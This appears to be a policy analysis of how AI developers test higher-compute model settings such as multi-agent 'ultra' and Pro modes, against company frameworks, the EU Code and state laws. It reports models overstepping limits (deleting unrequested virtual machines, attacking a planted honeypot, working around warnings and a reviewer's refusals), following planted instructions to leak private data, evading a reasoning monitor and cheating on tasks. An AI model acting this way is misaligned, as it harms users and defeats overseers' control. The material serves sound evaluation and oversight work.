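Max is one step above xhigh on OpenAI's reasoning effort scale. OpenAI describes it as giving the model extra time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise, so it is a form of sequential compute. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 in Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) or ChatGPT Work (its product for professional tasks) can turn on max. Ultra, which runs four agents by default, is limited to paying customers. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in the ordinary chat product and gave developers a way to build something like ultra.

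When independent samples each attempt the whole task, one good sample can be enough. A team of subagents splits the task into easier parts, but the result may need every part to be right. If each of four parts has a 95% chance of being right, all four will be right only 81% of the time, unless the primary agent catches the mistakes.

A selector can discard an unsafe sample, but if a subagent deletes a file or uses a password it shouldn't, choosing another agent's work doesn't undo the action. If each of four agents has a 2% chance of such an action, at least one of them takes it in 7.8% of runs. The real increase may be smaller, because each agent does less of the work and so has fewer chances to do something unsafe. Splitting a task could also weaken refusals, since a subagent that sees only a fragment of a harmful project may not recognize its purpose. Testing a single agent can't measure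 any of these effects.

### What four agents added

OpenAI compared one agent with ultra's default team on three benchmarks. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether agents can produce input that triggers real flaws in web browsers' JavaScript engines. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Benchmark | Sol, one agent | Sol ultra, four agents | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
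| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 3.1 | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 3.1 | 11% |

OpenAI also ran 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro, but it reports those results only in charts. It concludes that adding agents produced better results in less time but used more tokens.

These gains are small. Two of the benchmarks had little room for improvement, but SEC-Bench Pro had plenty. The version OpenAI describes has 183 vulnerabilities, so ultra solved about six more. The standard error on a score near 71% is 3.3 points, slightly more than the gain. The comparison is more precise than this standard error suggests because both settings were tested on the same vulnerabilities, but a repeat could still easily show a gain of one point or five.

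Readers can also mistake ultra's results for Sol's. In the text of its launch post, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, but the table further down lists that score for ultra and 90.4% for Sol alone.

More time made a larger difference for a single agent on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, where the model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the challenges with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit.

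### Four separate attempts

Results for GPT-6 suggest that independent attempts can still raise scores far more than ultra did. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model released in September 2026, reports scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

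On SRE-Bench, four attempts added 11.2 points for Astra and 12.8 for Sol, while ultra's four cooperating agents added 1.8 to 3.1 points for Sol on other benchmarks. The SRE-Bench figures also assume a perfect selector, whereas ultra had to produce one result. But an attacker might still get much of the gain from multiple attempts, because someone who reverse-engineers a program can often check a reconstruction by running both versions on the same input.

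The two models gained for different reasons. If Sol's chance of success had been 55.9% on every task, four attempts would have solved 96% of them. It reached only 68.7%, so there must be many tasks it almost never solves. Astra's extra attempts removed 93% of its failures, so it could do nearly all the tasks but was unreliable on some. Testing each model with one attempt per task would have understated what Astra could do with repeated attempts by 11 points, on a skill that matters for finding flaws in commercial software.

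### Which settings the GPT-5.6 card covers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots capability scores across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving one score per test, which is close to what McFadyen and colleagues at AISI recommended. OpenAI describes the curves as varying how much the model thinks, with the number of agents a separate choice. In the card's text, OpenAI doesn't mention max, ultra or Sol Pro, or repeat the April rule about testing Pro separately where it could matter.

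The preview post comes closest to explaining why OpenAI left out ultra. It says that "No evaluation can represent every product configuration" and that OpenAI therefore keeps a rapid-response process for new jailbreaks. That is true of the countless ways developers can combine models and tools, but it is a weak reason for leaving out ultra, a named product that uses four agents by default and that OpenAI had already run on three benchmarks for the launch. One of those was SEC-Bench Pro, so the only score for ultra on a dangerous capability is in the launch post, while the card reports the same test for the three models without ultra.

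#### Biology

Some of the card's biology tables have a column for GPT-5.5 Pro but none for a GPT-5.6 Pro. Comparing Sol's results with the earlier Pro scores shows why this omission matters. The first three thresholds in the table are indicators for High, and the last three are for Critical.

| Biological test | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.34% | 55.5% | 31% |
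| ProtocolQA | 36.73% | 43.5% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 49.58% | 48.0% | 36.4% |
| Identifying proteins that bind a target | 0.0% | 7.6% | 30% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 16.5% | 13.7% | 90% |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | – | 0.529 | 0.600 |

The older Pro scored higher than the new flagship on two of the five tests they share and was level with it on a third. On these tests, a Pro setting raised scores roughly as much as a new model generation did, and Sol's results may be those of the second-best biology system OpenAI was selling.

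OpenAI already treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, so the only open question was whether they reached Critical. The margin argument holds for the protein and DNA results, which would stay below their thresholds even with 14 points added, twice the largest gain measured for GPT-5.5 Pro. The result on the last test is much closer to its threshold. In that test, the model gets 5,000 labelled variants of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier, and has to rank 1,000 new ones by how well their shells assemble. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings.

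Several agents might well do better on this test than one, because each could try a different prediction method and the labelled variants would give them a reliable way to compare results. But the score barely changed from GPT-5.5 (0.528) to Sol, so the data may be what limits it.

Even a pass would not have changed the classification. OpenAI explains in its August card for an update to GPT-5.6 that it decides on Critical by majority across the three tests, and that it skipped the AAV test for the updated models because their results on the other two were already below the thresholds. That is a good reason to skip a test, and OpenAI stated it openly. To apply the same reasoning to ultra or Sol Pro, OpenAI would have needed some estimate that neither setting could pass two of the three tests, and the scores above would have made that argument easy to write.

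#### Cybersecurity and self-improvement

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's case that Sol falls short of Critical rests on VulnLMP, a long-running search for flaws in well-defended software that it also used for GPT-5.5. OpenAI again used a harness that keeps many lines of investigation open in parallel. This setup is more like ultra than anything else in the card, and it probably used far more computation. Sol gained some control over a target through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash, but it still produced no complete exploit. The result is reasonable evidence about ultra, though OpenAI extends it only to the weaker Terra and Luna.

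OpenAI also replaced its hacking challenges, which earlier models had saturated, with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with high compute. Sol solved 96.7% of these, so the new set was already saturated when OpenAI published it.

AI self-improvement was the domain where a higher-compute result could still have moved GPT-5.6 up to High. Some margins there are wide, such as on a task that asks the model to speed up the training of a small language model, where Sol scored 9.69% and the best human solution scored 72.38%. OpenAI also noticed that higher effort sometimes lowered scores in a test on adapting existing models to new tasks, because the models tailored their work too narrowly to the evaluation.

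OpenAI used a high-compute harness on a set of 72 machine-learning problems, but only to produce strong solutions for comparison. It then ranked each model's ordinary solutions against them. It could also have reported the harness's results as a capability score, but did not.

#### Behaviour

The card doesn't give an effort level in its text for OpenAI's refusal and jailbreak tests. OpenAI compared how easily a monitor could follow the models' reasoning at several effort levels, including medium. For its deployment simulations, in which a new model rewrites the last step of real past conversations, it used a mix of efforts that matched actual use. The simulations therefore include high effort in proportion to how often people choose it, which makes them the best of these methods for a product with many settings. But each simulation replaces only one model's turn, so it can't show how a team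 of agents would divide a task or react to one another.

### Low effort for behaviour, maximum effort for capability

In August, OpenAI updated the models in ordinary ChatGPT and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for reasoning effort. OpenAI ran all its safety evaluations of the updated models at the lowest available effort, to match "the vast majority of usage", and its capability evaluations at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. Codex and ChatGPT Work, which offer the max and ultra settings, kept the July versions.

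Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the highest effort setting, so capability tests should start there. The total harm from everyday failures, such as a bad reply to a person in distress, depends on how the model behaves at the setting most people use. Testing at low effort also takes less compute, so testers can run more prompts.

"Upper bound" is too strong as a description of capability. Later in the same card, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, as it had in earlier cards. Maximum effort is the highest setting for a single agent, and a Pro setting, a team of agents or a user's own retries can go beyond it. Even for a single agent, maximum effort doesn't always score best, as the model-adaptation test showed. For the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI avoided that last problem by reporting the highest score across all effort settings.

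The behaviour half is weak because a rarely used setting can cause most of the harm. Suppose 95% of requests run at the lowest effort and lead to bad behaviour 0.1% of the time, while the other 5% run at maximum effort and lead to it 5% of the time. The overall rate is 0.345%, more than three times the low-effort rate, and maximum effort accounts for 72% of the bad behaviour. OpenAI's results can't rule this out for the August models because the card has no behaviour results at higher effort.

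Low effort is probably the stricter test for some kinds of behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra improved on Sol's factual accuracy most at very low reasoning settings, which suggests that Sol made the most errors when it answered quickly. Monitoring is also harder at low effort, because the model writes less reasoning for a monitor to read. In sabotage tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, Astra was better than Sol at evading a monitor that saw only its reasoning, especially at lower effort.

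### What models did at maximum effort

Higher effort settings may well make a model overstep its instructions more. In simulations based on its staff's coding work, OpenAI found that Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. In one real case, a user asked Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase over GPT-5.5 comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest effort settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely. The absolute rate was low. In a later simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses as this serious, or about one in 740.

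OpenAI ran several behaviour tests on GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. It built the best known one after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier models misbehaved while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. OpenAI took some of the hardest of those problems and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding infrastructure, for example in an internal software registry with a security flaw. The registry was a honeypot, a target planted to see whether the model would attack it. A well-behaved model should leave it alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail.

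| Test at maximum effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a reviewer's refusal of an action | 5% | 0% |

OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards and chose situations meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates don't describe normal use. In the launch post, OpenAI gives Sol's honeypot rate as 48.2% and doesn't explain the difference.

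These results show that serious overstepping can occur at a setting that the August safety tests did not cover, but not that high effort causes it. In the text of the card, OpenAI gives no lower-effort rate for any of the three tests, and Sol might have attacked the honeypot just as often at lower effort. Running the same tests at each effort level would show whether effort changes the rate. If it didn't, a low-effort result could represent the other levels, and OpenAI would have evidence for a practice that is now based on how people use the product.

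Testing at maximum effort can also make results harder to interpret. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. Awareness itself may not have increased, because longer reasoning leaves more room to mention it. Still, a good result is weaker evidence when the model shows awareness of the test in half the samples, so Apollo found little reassurance in Astra's low rates of misbehaviour.

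Despite its clean honeypot record, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets when AISI simulated hard security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake affected these results.

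### Astra Pro and agents that meet other agents

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra Pro to customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. In the card's sections on refusals, jailbreaks and alignment, OpenAI describes results for Astra and doesn't mention Astra Pro. OpenAI already rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, so a separate capability score for Astra Pro couldn't change the classification. A test of Astra Pro could still show whether the selector weakens refusals and whether the safeguards still work on a stronger system.

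One of those safeguards applies to teams as well as single agents. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's use of tools outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, and can stop an action that looks unauthorized. If this monitoring is as complete as OpenAI says, it includes each subagent's tool calls. It would not cover a Pro answer written without tools.

OpenAI has begun to test how agents behave towards one another. Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of a sample of its honeypot runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. In another test, the agent was supposed to browse the web but could reach only a simulated message board, where it found instructions to leak private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

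Both tests concern contact with strangers that the user didn't ask for. Ultra's agents, by contrast, are supposed to work together and have good reason to trust what they receive. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these measurements capture how readily an agent communicates with the same user's other agents in Codex, which it had seen in internal testing.

Cooperating agents might also copy one another's misconduct. An agent that sees a teammate get credit for cheating on a task may start to cheat as well. The tests with strangers don't measure this.

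Contagion of this kind would make single-agent results a poor guide to how a team behaves. For example, if four agents each cheat 2% of the time alone and act independently, the average rate stays at 2%. If the others see the first cheat succeed and each then copies it 90% of the time, the average rises to about 7.2%, and most of the cheating happens in a few runs where the whole team cheats. A primary agent comparing its subagents' work in those runs would find that they agree.

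Ultra's design may limit such copying. Its primary agent hands out the work and collects the results, so a subagent may never see what the others did. A cheat could still spread if the primary agent accepts one subagent's shortcut and passes the method on, or if agents contact each other directly, as OpenAI noticed in Codex. To measure how much teamwork changes behaviour, OpenAI could run the honeypot and warning tests on one agent and on ultra at the same effort. It could count a team's run as a failure if any of its agents breaks the rules.

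## What company frameworks and laws say about the tested setting

When a developer starts selling a higher-compute setting of a model it has already released, without changing the weights, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not always require a new evaluation. Neither do the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring one, because it lists an increase in inference compute among the changes that can require a developer to reassess a model.

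The new setting may therefore need little further work if the developer's first evaluation already covered the strongest setting it planned to sell.

### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version. OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, from July.

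| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | Deployments, including agent systems | Models, including checkpoints and versions | Publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
| Trigger for reassessment | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards | A later version with a capability increase that could undermine the case for release | Release of a "significantly more capable" model; otherwise a report every 3–6 months |
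| Elicitation standard | Highest-capability settings and best available scaffolds | "Appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | No specific standard |

OpenAI's framework fits compute settings best because it assesses deployments, and a Pro mode is a new deployment even if the weights haven't changed. But most new settings don't trigger an assessment. Once OpenAI has rated a model High and applied the matching safeguards, a new setting needs assessment only if it might reach Critical. OpenAI's rule for testing GPT-5.5 Pro separately follows similar logic.

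Google treats versions as one model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". A later version needs a full assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes these could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A higher-compute setting could meet both conditions without any further training. But Google typically checks for such changes after a post-training run. A setting that only adds samples or changes the selector doesn't involve one, so Google could follow this schedule and never check the setting. The first Deep Think would have been checked because it had extra reinforcement learning.

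Anthropic compares a newly deployed model with all the models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. It sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", and the comparison applies to a new compute setting only if Anthropic regards the setting as a model. The regular Risk Reports are a slow fallback. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a setting launched just after that date could be on sale for about seven months before the next report covers it.

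#### Which setting the companies promise to test

OpenAI has the most demanding elicitation standard. Its capability tests are supposed to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the system. Taken literally, this means the tests should include Pro or ultra wherever it is the strongest setting. OpenAI's published results don't show that they always did. OpenAI might argue that pass@12 and the VulnLMP harness bring out at least as much hacking ability as Pro. This is plausible, but OpenAI would need to show it for each test.

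Google writes that it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess systems that people will probably build with the model. Deep Think is such a system. But the words "seek" and "appropriate" let Google decide how much compute is enough.

Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but doesn't say how hard it will try to elicit capabilities. Earlier versions of its policy were more specific: the 2023 version mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation, and the 2024 version instead required Anthropic to match the efforts expected of adversaries. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N", though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

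#### Thresholds that include a cost limit

Google and Anthropic also have thresholds for automating AI research that depend on the cost of running the model. A model reaches Google's higher level if it can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Models meet one of Anthropic's two criteria if they can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

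A higher-compute setting can therefore have the required ability but fail the criterion because it costs too much. Suppose the standard setting costs half as much as the researchers but can't fully replace them, while a setting at 12 times the standard price can. That setting costs six times as much as the researchers, which exceeds Anthropic's limit. If its price then halves, it meets the criterion, although the model and setting are unchanged. No release would prompt a reassessment at that point, so the developer has to track prices as well as releases.

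Both companies can also conclude that they have crossed a threshold if they observe that AI has sharply accelerated their own progress. That observation already reflects whatever settings their staff use.

### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act's rules for new models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

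A developer that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including a justification for accepting its risks. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". One such ground is a material change in capabilities through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the developer makes the change deliberately and offers it on the market, it must first finish a full risk assessment and the updated report.

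A new setting on unchanged weights can therefore trigger the strongest duty in the Code, but not automatically. The closer the original result was to a dangerous level, the smaller the gain needed to undermine the justification, as in the margin argument applied to GPT-5.5 Pro.

Two other provisions let a developer set a more definite trigger. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, that is grounds for an update. A developer could write that its conclusions cover up to ten times the tested inference budget, in which case a setting with twenty times the tested budget would be grounds for an update. Measure 1.2 also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points. Developers choose these points and may define them by inference compute, but must justify them in a framework that the AI Office sees without redactions.

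#### Matching misusers and planned products

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the context in which people are expected to use the model. That context includes AI systems "planned or considered for the model".

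When a developer already plans to sell a mode, Appendix 3.2 matters more than the rule on updates. OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro in the GPT-5 system card, so it clearly had the product in mind when it assessed the model. On a natural reading of the appendix, the original evaluation should have included a comparable parallel set-up wherever this could affect a systemic risk. OpenAI did this for biology. To justify not doing so for other risks, it could cite the Code's principle of proportionality or tests that already allowed many attempts.

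The Code doesn't specify how much misusers could spend, but its rules on protecting model weights define non-state attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals spending up to €1 million over several months. Misusers may have much less money, but even €10,000 would pay for about 1,000 of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs, which cost $10 each on average. An evaluation that allows one attempt per task would fall far short of that many attempts.

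Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has met these standards, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the developer must publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI or Google may have given the Office results for a higher-compute setting that do not appear in a public card.

#### Using one assessment for a similar model

The Code also allows a developer to rely on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For each risk, three conditions apply:

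- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour, safeguards or other characteristics that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

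A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation of that risk. The Code doesn't say whether a compute setting counts as a separate model version. If it does, sharing an underlying model is not enough, and the developer has to run at least some benchmarks on the setting itself.

GPT-5.5 Pro would not clearly have qualified by comparison with GPT-5.5, because it scored higher on most of the biological tests. GPT-5.5 would have had a much stronger case by comparison with Pro, since it scored higher on only two of the tests, by less than a point each. OpenAI could have assessed Pro fully and then used short benchmarks to show that the standard setting was no more capable in biology.

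The third condition is weaker for refusals and deception, because a developer that has not measured how its selector treats unsafe samples may not know of any difference. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring a wide enough safety margin where information is missing.

### How unevenly developers report attempts and compute

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, shows how far eight developers' public documents addressed Appendix 3.2. It lists elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). These companies may have tried to elicit their models' abilities without writing about it.

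| Developer and model | Attempts and compute reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits for hacking; pass@5 for long virology questions; extended thinking for some tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Pass@12 for hacking; multiple runs for AI self-improvement |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–50 attempts for hacking; 50 retries for deceptive alignment; time budgets for AI research |

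Even these three developers' results are hard to compare. A model with an independent 5% chance of success per attempt would score 23% at pass@5, 46% at pass@12 and 92% at pass@50. Google's time budgets for AI research are more informative because they divide the same total of about 32 hours in two ways, into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

Anthropic's multi-attempt reporting also differs between risks. For Sonnet 4.5 it gave pass@5 on virology, while the prompt-injection results for Opus 4.5 described earlier cover 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Results at several attempt counts are more useful for judging a parallel setting because they show how quickly the risk grows. All these models date from 2025, so the comparison is better evidence of the lack of a common standard than of any developer's current practice.

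### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to a California Legislature analysis. The developer must publish it "before, or concurrently with" deployment (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same trigger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version that the governor signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect in January 2027.

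On an ordinary reading, a model with unchanged weights has not been modified, so a new compute setting would not need its own report. The argument for a wider reading is that the new setting gives customers a system with different abilities, a change that a public report should describe.

California leaves developers much of the decision about when a model has been modified enough to need a report, but those with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide. Google's test for a "substantial modification" depends on what the model can do, so a compute setting could qualify if Google counts the setting as a version. A developer that defined modification by changes to the weights would not count the same setting as a modification, even if the product were identical.

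Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish under the law, so some of this company wording is legally binding. But the binding text may not be a company's best-known framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover SB 53 and the EU Code, and Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

Neither state's trigger requires new tests. Much of the Californian report is basic information. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* lists items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, but the summary for a Pro setting could rely on tests of the standard setting.

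The laws apply more clearly when a new setting comes with a new model. The upgraded Deep Think of February 2026 was the first public product to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 3.1 Pro was a new or substantially modified frontier model, California required a report by the day of that release. Google published its model card for 3.1 Pro a week later. The report doesn't have to be a model card, so Google may have met the requirement another way.

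Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Inference compute doesn't count, so a smaller model remains outside the laws even if hundreds of parallel samples give it the abilities of a larger one. New York's law exempts companies that only build on other developers' models. An outside company that built its own version of Pro around GPT-5.4 would not have to file a report, although its customers might get much the same abilities.

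### The case for a fixed trigger

A developer that tests a setting only when it expects a material difference has to estimate the result before deciding whether to measure it, and it makes that estimate while it has a commercial reason to launch quickly. A trigger fixed in advance avoids both problems, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. METR's (2025) template framework for developers defines specific trigger points for both light and full evaluations, during development and after release.

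The trigger could be a multiple of inference compute or a measured gain in score. The table applies an example of each, four times the compute and a gain of five percentage points, to settings described earlier. Both numbers are only illustrative.

| Setting | Extra compute | Gain over the standard setting | 4× rule | 5-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | About 10× the price | None on Epoch AI's index; 7.8 points on a word puzzle | Test | Depends on the benchmark |
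| GPT-5.5 Pro | About 10× | Up to 6.9 points in biology | Test | Test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol ultra | Four agents | Up to 3.1 points on three benchmarks | Borderline | No test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, six hours instead of two | Up to 3× | 8.8 points on ExploitGym | No test | Test |

A compute rule is easy to apply because the developer knows how much compute a setting uses before running any tests, but it predicts danger poorly. The largest gain in the table, on a test of writing exploits, came from the smallest increase in compute. The rule would also miss improvements to the selector, which sharply raised scores on Yang and colleagues' contest problems without any new samples.

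The baseline for a compute rule also has to be the last setting the developer fully tested. If each new setting is compared with the one before it, a developer could double the compute four times, reaching 16 times the tested level, without triggering a 4× rule.

A rule based on score gains is closer to what matters, but it depends on good tests. A five-point rule could never take effect on a test as saturated as OpenAI's professional hacking challenges. Noise can also trigger the rule when there is no real gain. On a test with 180 questions and scores around 80%, a new setting that is exactly as capable as the old one would still score at least five points higher about 12% of the time, if their errors were independent. Across seven such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be nearly 60%. Using the same questions for both settings lowers that figure, and a false alarm leads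 only to a further test.

### The case for developer judgement

A family of three models with five effort levels and three team sizes has 45 settings, and most of them differ little in risk. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk, so fully evaluating every setting isn't feasible. A developer can reasonably skip a setting that is weaker than one it has tested, or a test whose result couldn't change any decision.

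Fixed rules can also make testing worse. Anthropic originally required new evaluations every three months. In 2024, it switched to a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training progress) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave room for a sixfold increase in scale, because it couldn't predict capabilities well enough to apply it.

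The 2026 rewrite went further and removed the fourfold trigger. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new version's "fundamental design principle" and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also warns that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

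These are good reasons not to require a full evaluation for every setting, but they only weakly support running no test at all. At the price and answer length used earlier for GPT-5.4 Pro, 1,000 short questions would cost about $1,800. Developers could avoid most of the cost of full evaluations by running a light test when a fixed trigger is met, then using the results to judge whether a full evaluation is needed. The EU Code already has this two-stage structure but lets each developer set the numbers. The light test should run whenever a setting exceeds the tested compute by a stated multiple or uses a new selector, and it should cover both refusals and capabilities. If the developer then decides against a full evaluation, it should publish the light test results and its reason.
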